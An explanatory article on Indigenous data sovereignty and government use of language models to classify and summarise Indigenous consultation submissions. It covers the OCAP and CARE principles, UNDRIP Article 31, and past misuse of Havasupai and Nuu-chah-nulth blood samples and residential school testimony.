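# Indigenous data sovereignty and government use of AI to process Indigenous submissions

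## What happens when a government uses AI to read Indigenous submissions?

Governments in New Zealand, Australia, the United Kingdom and Canada use language models to process what the public sends them during consultations. A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that can classify, translate, summarise and write text. Some submissions come from Indigenous nations, tribes and communities, many of which hold that they have a right to govern how others collect, own and use information from and about them. This right is usually called Indigenous data sovereignty. People disagree about whether it covers a document that a tribe has sent to a ministry, and about whose agreement the ministry needs before it runs that document through a model.

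A submission is a written or spoken response that a person or group gives to a government body or parliamentary committee during a consultation. New Zealanders make submissions to city councils about local plans, to ministries about early proposals, and to select committees, the groups of MPs that examine bills. Submitters include private citizens, companies, charities and professional bodies, as well as iwi (Māori tribes) and hapū (the smaller kin groups within them).

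Officials have to turn this material into something a decision-maker can use. In *The summer of 300,000 submissions* (Collins, 2025), Gabor Hellyer, a principal clerk at New Zealand's Parliament, describes the work. Parliament's staff check each submission against the rules on swearing, racist language and abuse of MPs. Officials from the responsible ministry then analyse how many people support or oppose the bill and what themes they raise. When a ministry runs its own consultation, similar findings usually go into a public summary and a briefing to the minister.

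This routine is poorly suited to collective submissions, which a body sends on behalf of an Indigenous nation, tribe or organisation. The sender may be a party to a treaty with the state. In New Zealand that treaty is Te Tiriti o Waitangi, or the Treaty of Waitangi, the 1840 agreement between Māori chiefs and the British Crown, whose Māori and English texts differ. An iwi that writes to a ministry is writing to its treaty partner, which owes it duties beyond those it owes the general public. A tally of responses also counts the iwi's submission only once, although the iwi may speak for thousands of people who debated the text before approving it.

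Collective submissions can also contain knowledge that a community restricts, such as the site of a burial ground. Article 31 of the United Nations Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples recognises a right to control and protect traditional knowledge. Canadian chiefs cited the article in *Support for a First Nations Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a resolution of the Assembly of First Nations, the country's national First Nations organisation. Collective submissions come from different kinds of sender. When the Assembly answered a federal request for feedback on a law for national interest projects, it asserted collective and treaty rights, but it also asked how the Crown would invite the nations that hold those rights to respond.

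### Why officials turn to software

Officials' main reason for using AI is the volume of submissions. The Treaty Principles Bill, which would have defined the principles of the Treaty of Waitangi in law, drew more than 300,000 submissions in the summer of 2024–25, and more than 16,000 people asked to speak to the committee. Collins compares the number of submissions with earlier peaks of 21,533 on same-sex marriage in 2013, 39,159 on assisted dying in 2019 and 107,000 on conversion practices in 2021. Hellyer's office has about 35 staff, who would normally handle about 200,000 submissions over three years.

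David Wilson, the Clerk of the House of Representatives, told the public broadcaster RNZ that if such large volumes of submissions recur, people will no longer be able to deal with them in a reasonable time (*How and why artificial intelligence is being used to process your submissions*, 2025). Wilson's office does not use AI to process submissions. Each select committee decides for itself whether to use it, and there are no central guidelines.

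Eddie Clark, a public law lecturer at Victoria University of Wellington, replied that staff did read the 100,000-odd submissions of 2021, and that they needed time and money to do it. Rough arithmetic partly supports him. At five minutes each, reading 300,000 submissions would take 25,000 hours, or about 18 weeks for 35 people doing nothing else, which is expensive but possible.

The argument that officials need AI because there are too many submissions to read is also weakest for collective submissions. If every iwi in New Zealand had written about the Treaty Principles Bill, their submissions would have been a tiny fraction of the total, and people could have read them all. But officials would first have had to find them, and they often use software for that.

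### One submission, step by step

In a hypothetical example, an iwi with 12,000 members answers a ministry's proposal on who may take water from rivers. Its thirty-page submission is mostly in English, with several passages in te reo Māori, the Māori language. The iwi supports a cap on the total taken but rejects the ministry's assumption that the Crown may allocate the water under that cap, saying it never gave up authority over the river. An appendix gives the location of a spring that two hapū use in burial rites. Four hundred members send in the same text under their own names, and some add a paragraph about their family. Governments differ in how many of the steps below they automate.

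Removing duplicates tends to be an early step, in which software groups near-identical texts. Officials choose how alike two texts must be to be grouped, and whether a group counts as one submission or many. The committee on the Treaty Principles Bill counted every submission that came through Parliament's website, including form letters. With a crude setting, the ministry keeps one text out of 401 and loses the family paragraphs. It may keep a member's copy and drop the one that the iwi signed.

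Software then detects the language of each text. A detector that returns one label per document will mark the thirty pages as English, and the Māori passages will go untranslated through every later step. If a model does translate them, its choice of a single word can change the meaning of a claim. In the Māori text of Te Tiriti the chiefs keep *tino rangatiratanga*, roughly full chiefly authority, while the matching English clause promises them undisturbed possession of their lands and other property. If a model translates the iwi's *rangatiratanga* over the river as "ownership", it changes a claim about who governs into a claim about property.

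The next step is labelling the type of submitter. Officials write the list of types, and if it offers only "individual", "business", "community organisation" and "other", the iwi is labelled a community organisation, as an angling club would be. After that, nothing in the data identifies it as a treaty party. This is probably the easiest step to get right, and the others depend on it, since a team that cannot identify the collective submissions cannot handle them differently.

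Stance classification assigns each submission a label such as support, oppose or unclear. Xinyu Fu, a planning researcher at the University of Waikato, ran a pilot with Hamilton City Council in which ChatGPT extracted five things from each response: stance, reasons, decisions sought, sentiment and planning topics. Fu told RNZ that slightly rewording the instructions may change the answers. A single label also can't record that the imagined iwi supports the cap but denies the Crown's power to allocate. If its submission is labelled "support", the ministry counts the iwi as backing a scheme whose legal basis it rejects. Hamilton's design would preserve more of the iwi's position because it recorded reasons and requested decisions alongside the stance.

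Software can also group submissions by theme, using either a list that officials supply or topics that a model proposes after processing the whole set. If most submitters write about water quality and farm incomes, an iwi's argument about jurisdiction may be filed under "water quality" or a catch-all such as "Māori interests". If only a few iwi make that argument, it may be too rare to count as a theme.

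Next, a model summarises the submission. It might condense the thirty pages to "some Māori groups raised concerns about allocation", which is true but omits who objected, on what grounds and on behalf of how many people. The summary could also repeat the location of the spring, and if nobody catches it, the ministry will publish knowledge that the hapū restrict.

In the last step, officials brief the minister, and they may draft the briefing from the summary instead of the submissions. Unless staff and decision-makers also read the submissions, a minister could reject the iwi's central argument without knowing that anyone had made it. Nelson City Council in New Zealand used an AI tool for a first draft of its report to councillors on 1,505 submissions, but staff and elected members still read every one, and the council disclosed the trial on the submission form.

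Human analysts make mistakes at all of these steps too. Fu points out that they tire, get bored and favour some viewpoints, whereas a well-instructed model is consistent. But if the instruction is wrong, a consistent model gives every iwi the same wrong label. How often models get such texts wrong is an empirical question.

### Classifying and summarising, processing and training

When an AI model classifies a submission, it chooses a label from a fixed set, so officials can measure its error by having a person label the same text and counting the disagreements. A summary is new text, and many different summaries of one document are acceptable. A reader who has only the summary cannot see what the model left out. Checking the summary takes someone who knows the original, and for a collective submission that person may well work for the iwi.

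Processing a text with AI is also different from training a model on it. In processing, an official gives the text to a finished model and gets an output, and the model does not change. The risks depend on where the text is sent and who keeps a copy. In training, developers use the text to adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights. They cannot easily remove the text afterwards, and the model may reproduce parts of it for other users. Agreement to processing therefore does not imply agreement to training, and a ministry can rule out training in its contract with the supplier.

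New Zealand's Parliament posts submissions to select committees on its website with the contact details removed, so anyone can copy them, including companies that collect text to train AI models. A ministry's promise about its own supplier does not bind those companies.

### How common the practice is

In 2024, New Zealand's Ministry of Transport used AI to analyse submissions on speed limits and its draft land transport policy. According to RNZ's *Government using artificial intelligence to analyse public submissions* (2024), the ministry told the public it was using AI, ran the pilot in a contained area of its network and assessed the privacy risks. The Ministry for Regulation later used a model to classify most of the 22,821 submissions on a proposed Regulatory Standards Bill. *MBIE abandons AI policy in same month AI expansion recommended* (Pennington, 2026) reports that the Ministry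 of Business, Innovation and Employment dropped work on an AI policy in March 2026, after staff had raised concerns about Māori data sovereignty. That month, the ministry also first tried using AI to draft ministers' replies to letters from the public.

Australia was more cautious when it consulted on rules for AI in high-risk settings. The OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes a project that began in 2024, in which officials removed identifying details, let respondents opt out, and had people read every response alongside the AI summaries. Officials also had to deal with software faults and unpredictable costs.

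British consultations seldom involve Indigenous nations, but the UK has built a single tool, Consult, for its whole government. *Consult*, an official record from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), describes software that extracts topics from responses and displays them to policy makers on dashboards. The Scottish Government was the first to use it on a live consultation, about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. DSIT hopes to save officials 75,000 days of manual analysis a year, which cost £20 million. By July 2026 demand exceeded capacity, and the tool's sign-up page, *Consult* (2026), gave 2027 as the date for a full rollout. The Department for Transport has a separate tool, and MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) describes a pilot on local plans that the housing ministry has funded.

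These are the cases that governments have disclosed. Teresa Scassa, a Canadian law professor, writes in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation* that it would be "astonishing" if officials had not already used generative AI on other consultations without saying so.

### Canada's consultation on its AI strategy

In October 2025 Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal industry department, held a 30-day public consultation on a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 respondents gave over 64,600 answers to 26 questions. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), officials used a commercial survey tool and four language models, from Cohere, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to clean the answers and sort them into themes and subthemes. Human reviewers checked the work at several stages, aiming for at least 90% of answers to be in the right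 category. At 90% accuracy, about 6,460 answers would have been miscategorised. ISED also took parts of the published summary directly from the models' output.

Blair Attard-Frost, a political scientist at the University of Alberta, objects in *Canada's new AI strategy is off to a bad start* that respondents could not opt out of the processing, and that ISED did not disclose whether it used their answers to train any model. Three of the four models came from American companies. Geist (2026) argues in *An Illusion of Consensus* that the government's summary hid real disagreement. A keyword count by the technology news site BetaKit, *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, also found a divided public. Both could test the summary because ISED had published the raw answers, a step that Scassa wants governments to make standard.

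First Nations, Inuit and Métis input is hard to find in ISED's summary. The respondent types include interested Canadians, business representatives, academics, governments or regulators, industry associations and privacy advocates, with no category for an Indigenous government or organisation. A First Nation's council would have had to choose "government" or "other". The breakdown by location covers ten provinces and two territories but omits Nunavut, where most people are Inuit, without explanation. Indigenous concerns appear briefly, in a worry about control over creative works that "Canadians and Indigenous communities" share and in half a bullet point on Indigenous data sovereignty principles. The summary doesn't attribute any view to a particular nation or count collective submissions.

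The department had other channels, including an expert task force that advised the minister. The head of the First Nations Technology Council sat on it, but the Assembly of First Nations protested that it had no seat. In a December 2025 resolution, the Assembly called on Canada to obtain free, prior and informed consent from any First Nations affected as the government expands AI in delivering services. In *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, which ISED published in June 2026, the government wrote that it had heard from First Nations, Métis and Inuit leaders.

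Earlier that month, Senator Paul Prosper had asked where the government stood on the Assembly's request for regulations that follow OCAP, the First Nations principles of ownership, control, access and possession. According to the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026), the government's representative, Pierre Moreau, answered that the idea was to protect Indigenous peoples' data and all Canadians' data together, through data centres under Canadian control. Canadian control determines which country's law applies to a submission, but it does not give the First Nation that wrote it any say over what officials do with it, which is OCAP's concern.

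## What is Indigenous data sovereignty, and does it cover a submission?

Indigenous data sovereignty applies to Indigenous data, meaning information in any form from or about Indigenous peoples, their lands, knowledge and interests. OCAP, which the Assembly of First Nations wants Canadian regulations to follow, is one of its oldest versions. The people who developed the idea were mostly thinking of censuses, health surveys and university research, in which outsiders collect information about a community and take it away. An iwi or First Nation, by contrast, writes its own submission and chooses to send it, so people who accept Indigenous data sovereignty can disagree about whether it covers submissions.

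### From OCAP to CARE

First Nations people working on a national health survey in Canada coined the name OCAP (ownership, control, access and possession) in 1998, after decades in which outside researchers had taken data from their communities. Ownership means a community collectively owns information about itself, much as a person owns personal details. Control covers every stage of a project, from the decision to begin it to the publication of results. Access means the community can see information about itself wherever someone else keeps it, and possession means it physically holds the data. Possession matters because a community whose data sits on a ministry's server depends on the ministry to honour the other three principles.

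The broader term spread after 2016, when the Māori demographer Tahu Kukutai and John Taylor of the Australian National University edited a volume on what the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples would mean for official statistics. Kukutai and other Māori researchers had already set up Te Mana Raraunga, the Māori data sovereignty network. Its six principles are rangatiratanga (authority), whakapapa (genealogy and relationships), whanaungatanga (obligations), kotahitanga (collective benefit), manaakitanga (reciprocity) and kaitiakitanga (guardianship). The reasoning, as Brown, West and colleagues (2026) explain in *Data Findability, Governance, and Community Engagement for Māori Research Data Sovereignty*, is that Māori data are a taonga, a treasured possession that people must actively protect, and that Māori law and institutions should govern them.

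Some Māori thinkers reject the language of property. *Māori tech expert pushes back against AI's grab for Indigenous knowledge* (Hill, 2026) reports that the technologist Amber Craig, at a summit in November 2026, described information as a living taonga with its own life force, genealogy and sacredness, which people look after but do not own. This view is hard to reconcile with the "ownership" in OCAP, but Craig reaches a similar practical conclusion, that the data should stay in Māori hands.

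In its 2018 principles, Australia's Maiam nayri Wingara collective claims control over how Indigenous data is created, stored and used. It also claims a right to data that is relevant to self-government and detailed enough for a community to see its own figures. So the movement wants governments to share data as well as to limit what they do with it. In a consultation, an iwi could therefore reasonably ask a ministry how it had coded the iwi's submission and what the iwi's own members had written.

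The CARE principles combine these national efforts into one international set. According to ELOKA, an Arctic data network, participants at a workshop in Gaborone, Botswana, drafted them on 8 November 2018. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance, which links the national networks, released them in September 2019. *The CARE principles for Indigenous data governance* (Carroll, Garba and colleagues, 2020) was their first formal publication. In its communiqué, summarised on the Native Nations Institute's *CARE Directs Us Home* page, the alliance calls CARE a minimum standard for all Indigenous data and puts the standards of local communities first. An official who wants to follow CARE should therefore start by finding out whether the iwi or First Nation has its own rules.

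### What CARE would mean for a pile of submissions

Suppose a ministry receives 20,000 submissions, 60 of them from iwi, hapū and Māori organisations. Applying the CARE principles to this consultation takes some interpretation, because they were written with research and open data in mind.

Collective benefit means designing data systems so that Indigenous peoples gain from the data. *Using Indigenous Standards to Implement the CARE Principles* includes a duty on governments to support Indigenous nations' own use and reuse of data. The official would send each iwi the results for its own submission and an analysis of what Māori submitters wrote about its district, in a form it could use for its own planning. If the ministry uses the material only to brief the minister, the iwi can benefit only if the briefing changes the policy.

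Authority to control is the most demanding of the four. It requires that Indigenous peoples and their governing bodies decide how data represents them, their lands and their knowledge. In a consultation, much of that representation is determined by the coding frame, the list of submitter types and themes that officials write before any software runs. To follow this principle, officials would agree the list with iwi in advance, which should prevent an iwi from being mislabelled as a community organisation.

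The official would also have to work out who holds the authority, and a Māori letterhead doesn't establish that. Te Mana Raraunga says on its *Submissions* page that it is run by volunteers who often lack time to consult the 800 people on its mailing list before writing. Such a submission is valuable expert opinion, but it doesn't have the same mandate as one that an iwi's elected body has debated and signed.

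Responsibility means that people who handle Indigenous data should publish evidence of how its use supports the self-determination of the people concerned. The official would tell the 60 submitters which model the ministry used, who checked its output and what errors they found. The sub-principles also cover Indigenous languages and worldviews, so the ministry might pay a fluent reader for submissions in te reo Māori instead of relying on machine translation.

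Ethics means putting the rights and wellbeing of Indigenous peoples first at every stage, including stages nobody has planned yet. Before any text went to a model, the official would have someone check the submission for restricted knowledge, and would record in the file why the iwi sent it and what limits apply to it. A colleague who wanted to train a new tool on old submissions five years later would then find those limits in the file.

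For 60 submissions this is perhaps a few weeks' work, which a ministry can manage. The CARE principles are less useful when Indigenous groups disagree. If two hapū claim authority over the same spring and only one wants the ministry to publish its location, the principles include no procedure for choosing between them, though local rules may.

### CARE and FAIR

The Global Indigenous Data Alliance wrote CARE partly in response to FAIR, a 2016 set of principles for making scientific data findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. FAIR addresses the concern that research data loses its value when a project ends and nobody can locate it, open it or link it to anything else. It recommends unique identifiers, standard formats and descriptions that both people and machines can read. In a FAIR collection, each submission would have a permanent number, machine-readable text and a clear licence.

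The four FAIR properties describe data without addressing who has power over it. A fully FAIR set of submissions could include the location of a burial ground in a standard format that any mapping program can open. *Promoting self-determined Indigenous data governance in Canada* reports that many Indigenous scholars doubt that peoples can exercise collective rights under FAIR alone. On its page about the CARE principles, the Global Indigenous Data Alliance objects that the open data movement does not fully engage with Indigenous rights and interests.

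The FAIR and CARE principles are compatible, though. Brown and colleagues stress that FAIR data need not be open, as long as the conditions of access are clear. *Operationalizing the CARE and FAIR Principles for Indigenous data futures* (Carroll, Herczog and colleagues, 2021) recommends using both together throughout the life of a dataset. For example, an archive could list an elder's testimony in its public catalogue, so that researchers know it exists, but require the hapū's agreement before anyone opens it. Brown and colleagues add that people cannot govern data they cannot find. A ministry therefore cannot follow CARE if it loses track of which submissions came from iwi.

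### The UN Declaration and Article 31

Supporters of Indigenous data sovereignty ground it in the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, which the General Assembly adopted in 2007. The Declaration is not a treaty and has no article on data. The closest is Article 31, which gives Indigenous peoples the right to "maintain, control, protect and develop" their cultural heritage, traditional knowledge and cultural expressions, as well as their intellectual property in these. Its examples include oral traditions, literatures, medicines, and knowledge of animals and plants. Under the article, states must work with Indigenous peoples to take effective measures to protect these rights.

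Article 31 plainly covers some of the material in submissions, such as an account of burial rites or an oral tradition about where a river once ran. It doesn't obviously cover a lawyer's argument about who may allocate water, let alone a statement like "I oppose this". To include these, supporters have to rely on more general articles, such as Article 3 on self-determination and Article 18 on taking part in decisions.

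The Expert Mechanism on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples, a seven-member body that advises the UN Human Rights Council, took this wider route in *Right of Indigenous Peoples to data* (2025). It found that more than a dozen articles, read together, imply a right to data. It separates sovereignty, which only Indigenous peoples can exercise, from governance, which governments and companies can put into practice. On this view, a ministry can't exercise Indigenous data sovereignty, but it can run its systems in a way that respects it.

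The study ends with formal advice to states, which touches on consultations but does not deal with submissions as such. The experts say Indigenous peoples should take part in analysing and interpreting data about themselves, and states should protect information about sacred sites and traditional knowledge. Anyone who holds or processes Indigenous data should give effect to Indigenous governance of it, including when they reuse it or run it through generative AI. The experts also want companies to archive the documents from consultations about projects on Indigenous land, and they see value in publishing information about consultations online.

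Governments have been receptive to the study but have committed to little. In October 2025, 23 states, including Australia and Canada but not New Zealand, put forward a draft resolution at the UN Human Rights Council, *Human rights and Indigenous Peoples* (2025), which encouraged states to "consider implementing" the study's advice. In April 2026, Hindou Oumarou Ibrahim, former chair of the UN Permanent Forum on Indigenous Issues, presented a study to the forum that recommended CARE for managing AI, according to Cugley's *Indigenous land defenders are being killed and AI is scraping their knowledge*.

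The Expert Mechanism held a panel on AI in July 2026, and the United Nations has put it online with an automatic transcript. Australia's representative told the panel that Indigenous peoples have the right to govern the collection, interpretation and use of data relating to their communities. At the same session, the Asia Indigenous Peoples Pact (AIPP, 2026) asked the experts for specific guidance on AI, which suggests that Indigenous organisations don't think the 2025 advice goes far enough.

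### Is a submission Indigenous data?

An Indigenous group's submission is Indigenous data under the usual definitions. The Expert Mechanism includes any information, in any format, that is "about, from or may affect" Indigenous peoples. Te Mana Raraunga's definition covers information about or from Māori. A submission by an iwi about its river meets both definitions.

However, the wider definition is too broad to settle how a ministry should treat a submission. If a farmers' group writes to oppose an iwi's claim to the river, its submission also "may affect" the iwi, but nobody thinks the iwi should control it. The experts write that the same rights and expectations cannot apply to every type of data, and they distinguish data explicitly about Indigenous peoples from data that affects them indirectly. So a ministry that agrees a submission is Indigenous data still has to work out what it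 owes the people who sent it.

The contents of a submission give a better reason to take the claim seriously. To show that it has a say over a place, an iwi often sets out its whakapapa, the lines of descent that tie its people to the land, naming the dead and sometimes the living. It may explain why a site is tapu, or sacred and restricted, or describe when fish run and how families harvest them. The Māori data specialist Karaitiana Taiuru went further in a panel discussion about Māori data sovereignty, saying, in Cugley's account, that "all data is whakapapa". On that view, Māori data sovereignty would cover every submission by a Māori person, however short.

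It also matters what officials do with a submission. Brown and colleagues define research data as data that people systematically collect, generate or analyse to answer a question, as distinct from records of everyday administration. A letter to a minister is an administrative record, but once officials have coded thousands of letters by theme and stance to find out what people think, they have produced something very like research data. Indigenous scholars developed most of their rules for research data.

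### The objection that submissions are public

A submission is also a political message, sent voluntarily by someone who wants officials and politicians to read it, quote it and change their plans because of it. A submission to a New Zealand select committee normally becomes a permanent public record, open to journalists, historians and the submitter's opponents. Voters need that record to check whether MPs ignored what people told them. Te Mana Raraunga posts its own submissions online for anyone to download, including one to a select committee on a statistics bill and another on the Treaty Principles Bill.

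Control over reuse could also hurt Indigenous submitters. Geist and BetaKit challenged the Canadian government's account of its AI consultation by analysing other people's answers, without asking each of the 11,300 respondents for permission. If every respondent had held a veto, outsiders could hardly have tested the official summary. An iwi that suspects a ministry of hiding Māori opposition to a bill needs the same freedom to analyse other people's submissions.

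The usual reply is that publishing a text settles who may read it, but not who may process it, combine it with other texts or reuse it. A list of Indigenous rights in data from the Native Nations Institute (2023), a centre at the University of Arizona, reflects this distinction. It includes a right to refuse certain uses and a right to control how data move and how others query them, both separate from any right to keep the data private.

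Ordinary law often makes the same distinction. Anyone may read a library book, but copyright stops them from republishing it. In 1989 the US Supreme Court considered whether journalists could obtain the FBI's computerised summary of a man's criminal record. The Court held that the summary raised a privacy interest that the scattered records did not, even though every entry might have been public in some courthouse or police station. That case concerned one person's privacy under American law, but the reasoning carries over to a model that gathers every sacred site mentioned in thousands of submissions. Creative Commons, which writes licences for sharing work freely, has also joined the Indigenous organisation Local Contexts to align open licences with Indigenous data sovereignty. Smith's *Guidance for Indigenous Collections and Indigenous Data* sets out their recommendations.

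The reply is weaker on processing than on combination and reuse. A search engine, a screen reader and a keyword count all process text, and a right to forbid them would amount to a right to forbid reading. One project shows what limits practitioners have set. Azin, Caudill and colleagues (2026), in *IKTRACE*, used language models and other software to find Indigenous knowledge in 417 published documents on the Canadian Arctic, about 31,000 pages. Inuit partners helped write the categories and claimed a right to control how others present their knowledge in writing. An expert who works closely with Indigenous communities checked a fifth of the names and terms that one tool had extracted and accepted about 95% of them. The communities have yet to do their own checks.

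Azin and colleagues sent this material to commercial models, and they list its already being public as one of their safeguards. So a project designed around Indigenous data sovereignty treated publication as reason enough to process a text, but kept the categories and results under community control. That seems a sensible division for most published submissions. It doesn't follow that every stage of a ministry's analysis needs the same agreement, or that no stage needs it.

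### Three examples

A submission might be a single line, "I oppose this bill", from a woman who has ticked a box to say she is Māori. Te Mana Raraunga's definition of Māori data includes it because it comes from a Māori person, but the definition that Brown and colleagues use, data about Māori people, culture or environments, probably doesn't. The line contains no knowledge that anyone could misuse, and she presumably wants the ministry to count it correctly. Ordinary privacy rules and an accurate count give her most of what she needs. Asking her iwi for permission to count it would be odd, since she wrote as a citizen and may disagree with her iwi's leaders.

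The position changes when the ministry adds up thousands of such lines. If it announces that 40% of Māori submitters support the bill, it has made a new claim about Māori as a group, which ministers may use against the iwi that oppose the bill. The figure is Indigenous data in the sense that matters most, even though hardly any of the sentences behind it were. Iwi have good grounds to ask how the ministry calculated it and whom it counted as Māori. The Expert Mechanism wants states to respect people's own decisions about whether to identify as Indigenous, so it matters whether submitters identified themselves or a model guessed from their surnames.

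The public-record objection is strongest when a submission makes a tribe's legal argument. Suppose an iwi argues in a twenty-page submission that the Crown never acquired the right to allocate the iwi's water. This is Indigenous data on almost any definition, but none of it is secret, and the iwi may well have posted it online and sent it to newspapers. No one who argues in public can forbid opponents to analyse the argument, and a ministry couldn't do its job if it needed a submitter's approval before criticising the submitter's case.

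The iwi still has a legitimate interest in how officials report its argument, because a minister who reads a two-line summary will take it as the iwi's position. A right to see and correct the summary before it goes to the minister would protect that interest and leave officials free to disagree with the argument. The same right would be useful to a trade union or a charity, but the iwi has a stronger claim to it because it speaks as a treaty partner about its own authority, and a mistake can misstate what a whole people has agreed to.

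Testimony that names burial grounds gives the strongest case for control. Suppose a planned road would cut through the place where an elder's ancestors lie. She has to tell officials the location in order to protect it, but that does not mean she agrees to treasure hunters knowing it. Article 31 of the Declaration covers her knowledge, and Article 12 adds a right to protect religious and cultural sites and to have access to them in privacy. The Expert Mechanism warns that digitising information about sacred sites can lead to their desecration.

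Ordinary privacy law would do little for her. Siri and Axelsson (2026) observe in *Collective interests, health research ethics and data governance for Indigenous Sámi populations* that Europe's data protection law is robust for individuals but offers limited safeguards for collective rights. If an official removes her name and address, the document may be safe for her as an individual, but the grave is as exposed as before. Copyright would not help either, because it protects her words, not the grave's location.

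How well the testimony can be protected depends largely on where she sends it. A ministry can keep the passage away from the model, store it separately and leave it out of anything it publishes. A New Zealand select committee can agree to hear evidence in private, but she has to know to ask before she submits. If she doesn't ask and Parliament publishes her submission on its website, it is too late for the distinction between reading and reuse to protect the site. The distinction still gives officials a reason not to feed the page into a mapping tool, and the hapū a reason to ask Parliament to take it down.

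## How has data about Indigenous peoples been taken and misused before?

Indigenous organisations want a say over what happens to a submission after officials have read it, partly because outsiders have often collected information from their communities for one purpose and then used it for another. In two of the best documented cases, researchers kept blood samples for years and used them in studies that the donors had never heard of. In the case most similar to a consultation, survivors of Canadian residential schools described their abuse in a compensation process that the state had agreed to, and the courts later had to settle who could decide what happened to the records.

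### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are a small tribe who live in the Grand Canyon. Around 1990, two researchers at Arizona State University collected hundreds of blood samples from them for research on diabetes, a common and serious disease in the tribe. Blood has spiritual significance for the Havasupai. According to Stanford Law School's *The Havasupai Case and How to Make Consent Forms Better*, people gave samples anyway because they believed the research might lead to a cure.

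In 2003 the tribe learned that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's origins. Amy Harmon reported in the New York Times in 2010 that this was discovered when Carletta Tilousi, a Havasupai woman, went to hear a doctoral student defend a thesis that used the blood. The Embryo Project Encyclopedia, which Arizona State University publishes, describes all these topics as highly taboo in Havasupai culture. The research on origins also contradicted the tribe's own account, in which its people come from the canyon.

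The two sides never agreed on what the donors had consented to. Couzin-Frankel (2010) reported in *DNA Returned To Tribe, Raising Questions About Consent* that some tribe members had signed forms that allowed researchers to study the samples broadly. The members answered that they had understood the project to be about diabetes. Therese Markow, the geneticist at the centre of the case, defended the work in a letter to the New York Times, writing that a state investigation had found no misconduct and that a federal judge had dismissed several claims, including lack of informed consent.

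After six years of litigation, the university agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 tribe members and return the samples. The Arizona Board of Regents (2010), which governs the university, and the tribe jointly announced the settlement and plans to work together. Because the parties settled, no court ruled on whether a broadly worded consent form covers a use that the signers did not expect. Mello and Wolf (2010) concluded in *The Havasupai Indian Tribe Case* that the case left open what counts as adequate consent when researchers store samples and later use them in unrelated studies.

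Ministries could easily create the same problem. If a consultation form says that the government "may use submissions to improve its services", a lawyer could argue that this allows almost any use, even though the people who filled in the form thought they were writing about a river.

### The Nuu-chah-nulth blood samples

The Nuu-chah-nulth, a group of First Nations on the west coast of Vancouver Island, have a high rate of arthritis. Between 1982 and 1985, the geneticist Richard Ward collected 883 vials of their blood to find out why. Health Canada paid $330,000 for the study, which Wiwchar (2004) describes as the largest genetic study of a First Nations population in Canada at the time. The Nuu-chah-nulth newspaper Ha-Shilth-Sa, whose reporting brought the case to light in 2000, says in *Genetic researcher uses Nuu-chah-nulth blood for unapproved studies in Genetic Anthropology* that the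 form the donors signed dealt specifically with rheumatic diseases.

Ward used the blood for research on mitochondrial DNA, which people inherit from their mothers and geneticists use to trace ancestry. He took it with him when he moved to Oxford, kept it in a freezer and lent it to other researchers. The journalist Rex Dalton reported that one of the resulting projects looked at how intravenous drug use spreads certain viruses. A study like that can stigmatize a whole community, including people who never gave blood. Katherine Frank, who had given her own blood and let the researchers take her children's, said in Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Blood taken for research destroyed*, "To use it for something else without our permission is very wrong."

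In Ha-Shilth-Sa's *Ward Responds*, Ward said he had always honoured requests to withdraw or have samples destroyed, as the original consent form promised. The interviewer asked how anyone could have made such a request without knowing where Ward or the blood was, and Ward accepted that this was his fault. The donors could not use their right to withdraw because they had lost track of the samples.

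The vials were returned in 2004, about twenty years after Ward collected them, and Ha-Shilth-Sa later reported their destruction. The case also changed how some researchers work. In *DNA on loan*, Arbour and Cook (2006) proposed that researchers treat DNA as lent by a community for an agreed purpose, so that any new purpose requires a new agreement. A later team that studied COVID-19 among the Nuu-chah-nulth changed its methods because of what the community calls the "bad blood" study. The team held 50 meetings, 37 of them in Nuu-chah-nulth communities, and one member said the work took much longer as a result (Ha-Shilth-Sa, *Scientists use collaborative research methods in Nuu-chah-nulth COVID study*).

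### The residential school testimony

From the 1860s to the 1990s, Canada required more than 150,000 First Nations, Inuit and Métis children to attend residential schools, which churches ran with government money. Staff and other pupils abused thousands of them. Survivors sued, and in 2006 the government, the churches and the survivors' representatives reached a settlement. The settlement's Independent Assessment Process compensated people for sexual abuse, serious physical abuse and other wrongs with grave psychological effects.

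To make a claim, a survivor had to write a first-person account with dates, places and the name of the alleged abuser. If the parties did not settle the claim, an adjudicator questioned the survivor at a private hearing and then awarded points for each proven act and each lasting harm. According to the Supreme Court of Canada's *Canada (P.G.) c. Fontaine* (2017), survivors had filed 37,716 claims by June 2014. Lawyers for the Inuit told the Court that each file amounted to "a very dark and very partial biography". About a third of the claims alleged abuse by another student, who often came from the same community.

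The organisers promised survivors confidentiality, and everyone at a hearing had to sign an agreement to keep it. But the federal government, as the defendant, held copies of the files. As the process neared its end, the parties disagreed about what should happen to the files.

The Truth and Reconciliation Commission, which the same settlement had set up to record the history of the schools, argued that these were government records and belonged in the national archives. The federal government agreed, as did the National Centre for Truth and Reconciliation, which keeps the Commission's collection. The official in charge of the claims process wanted the files destroyed after a period in which survivors could choose to keep their own. The Assembly of First Nations and several Catholic bodies supported him, though the Catholic bodies had their own reasons for wanting the files destroyed.

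Phil Fontaine, who had led the Assembly during the negotiations, argued that sealing the files would not be enough. Even after a hundred years, he said, descendants or researchers could identify the pupils who had abused others, and the harm would start again in small communities. The National Centre replied that the wounds were still raw and that nobody could yet know how much the records would matter to later generations.

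An Ontario judge, Paul Perell, ordered the files destroyed after 15 years, except for those that survivors chose to preserve. He reasoned that the parties had bargained for confidentiality and that the law limits what a litigant may do with documents an opponent hands over for the case. He also found that sending the files to the archives would be a breach of confidence, which is the misuse of information received in confidence.

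On appeal, the Catholic bodies argued that archiving a survivor's file should require their consent as well as the survivor's. The Ontario Court of Appeal rejected this argument, holding that a survivor could decide alone. The Supreme Court upheld the destruction order in 2017, mainly because the settlement allowed for it. It agreed with the lower court that the settlement had put survivors "in control of their own stories".

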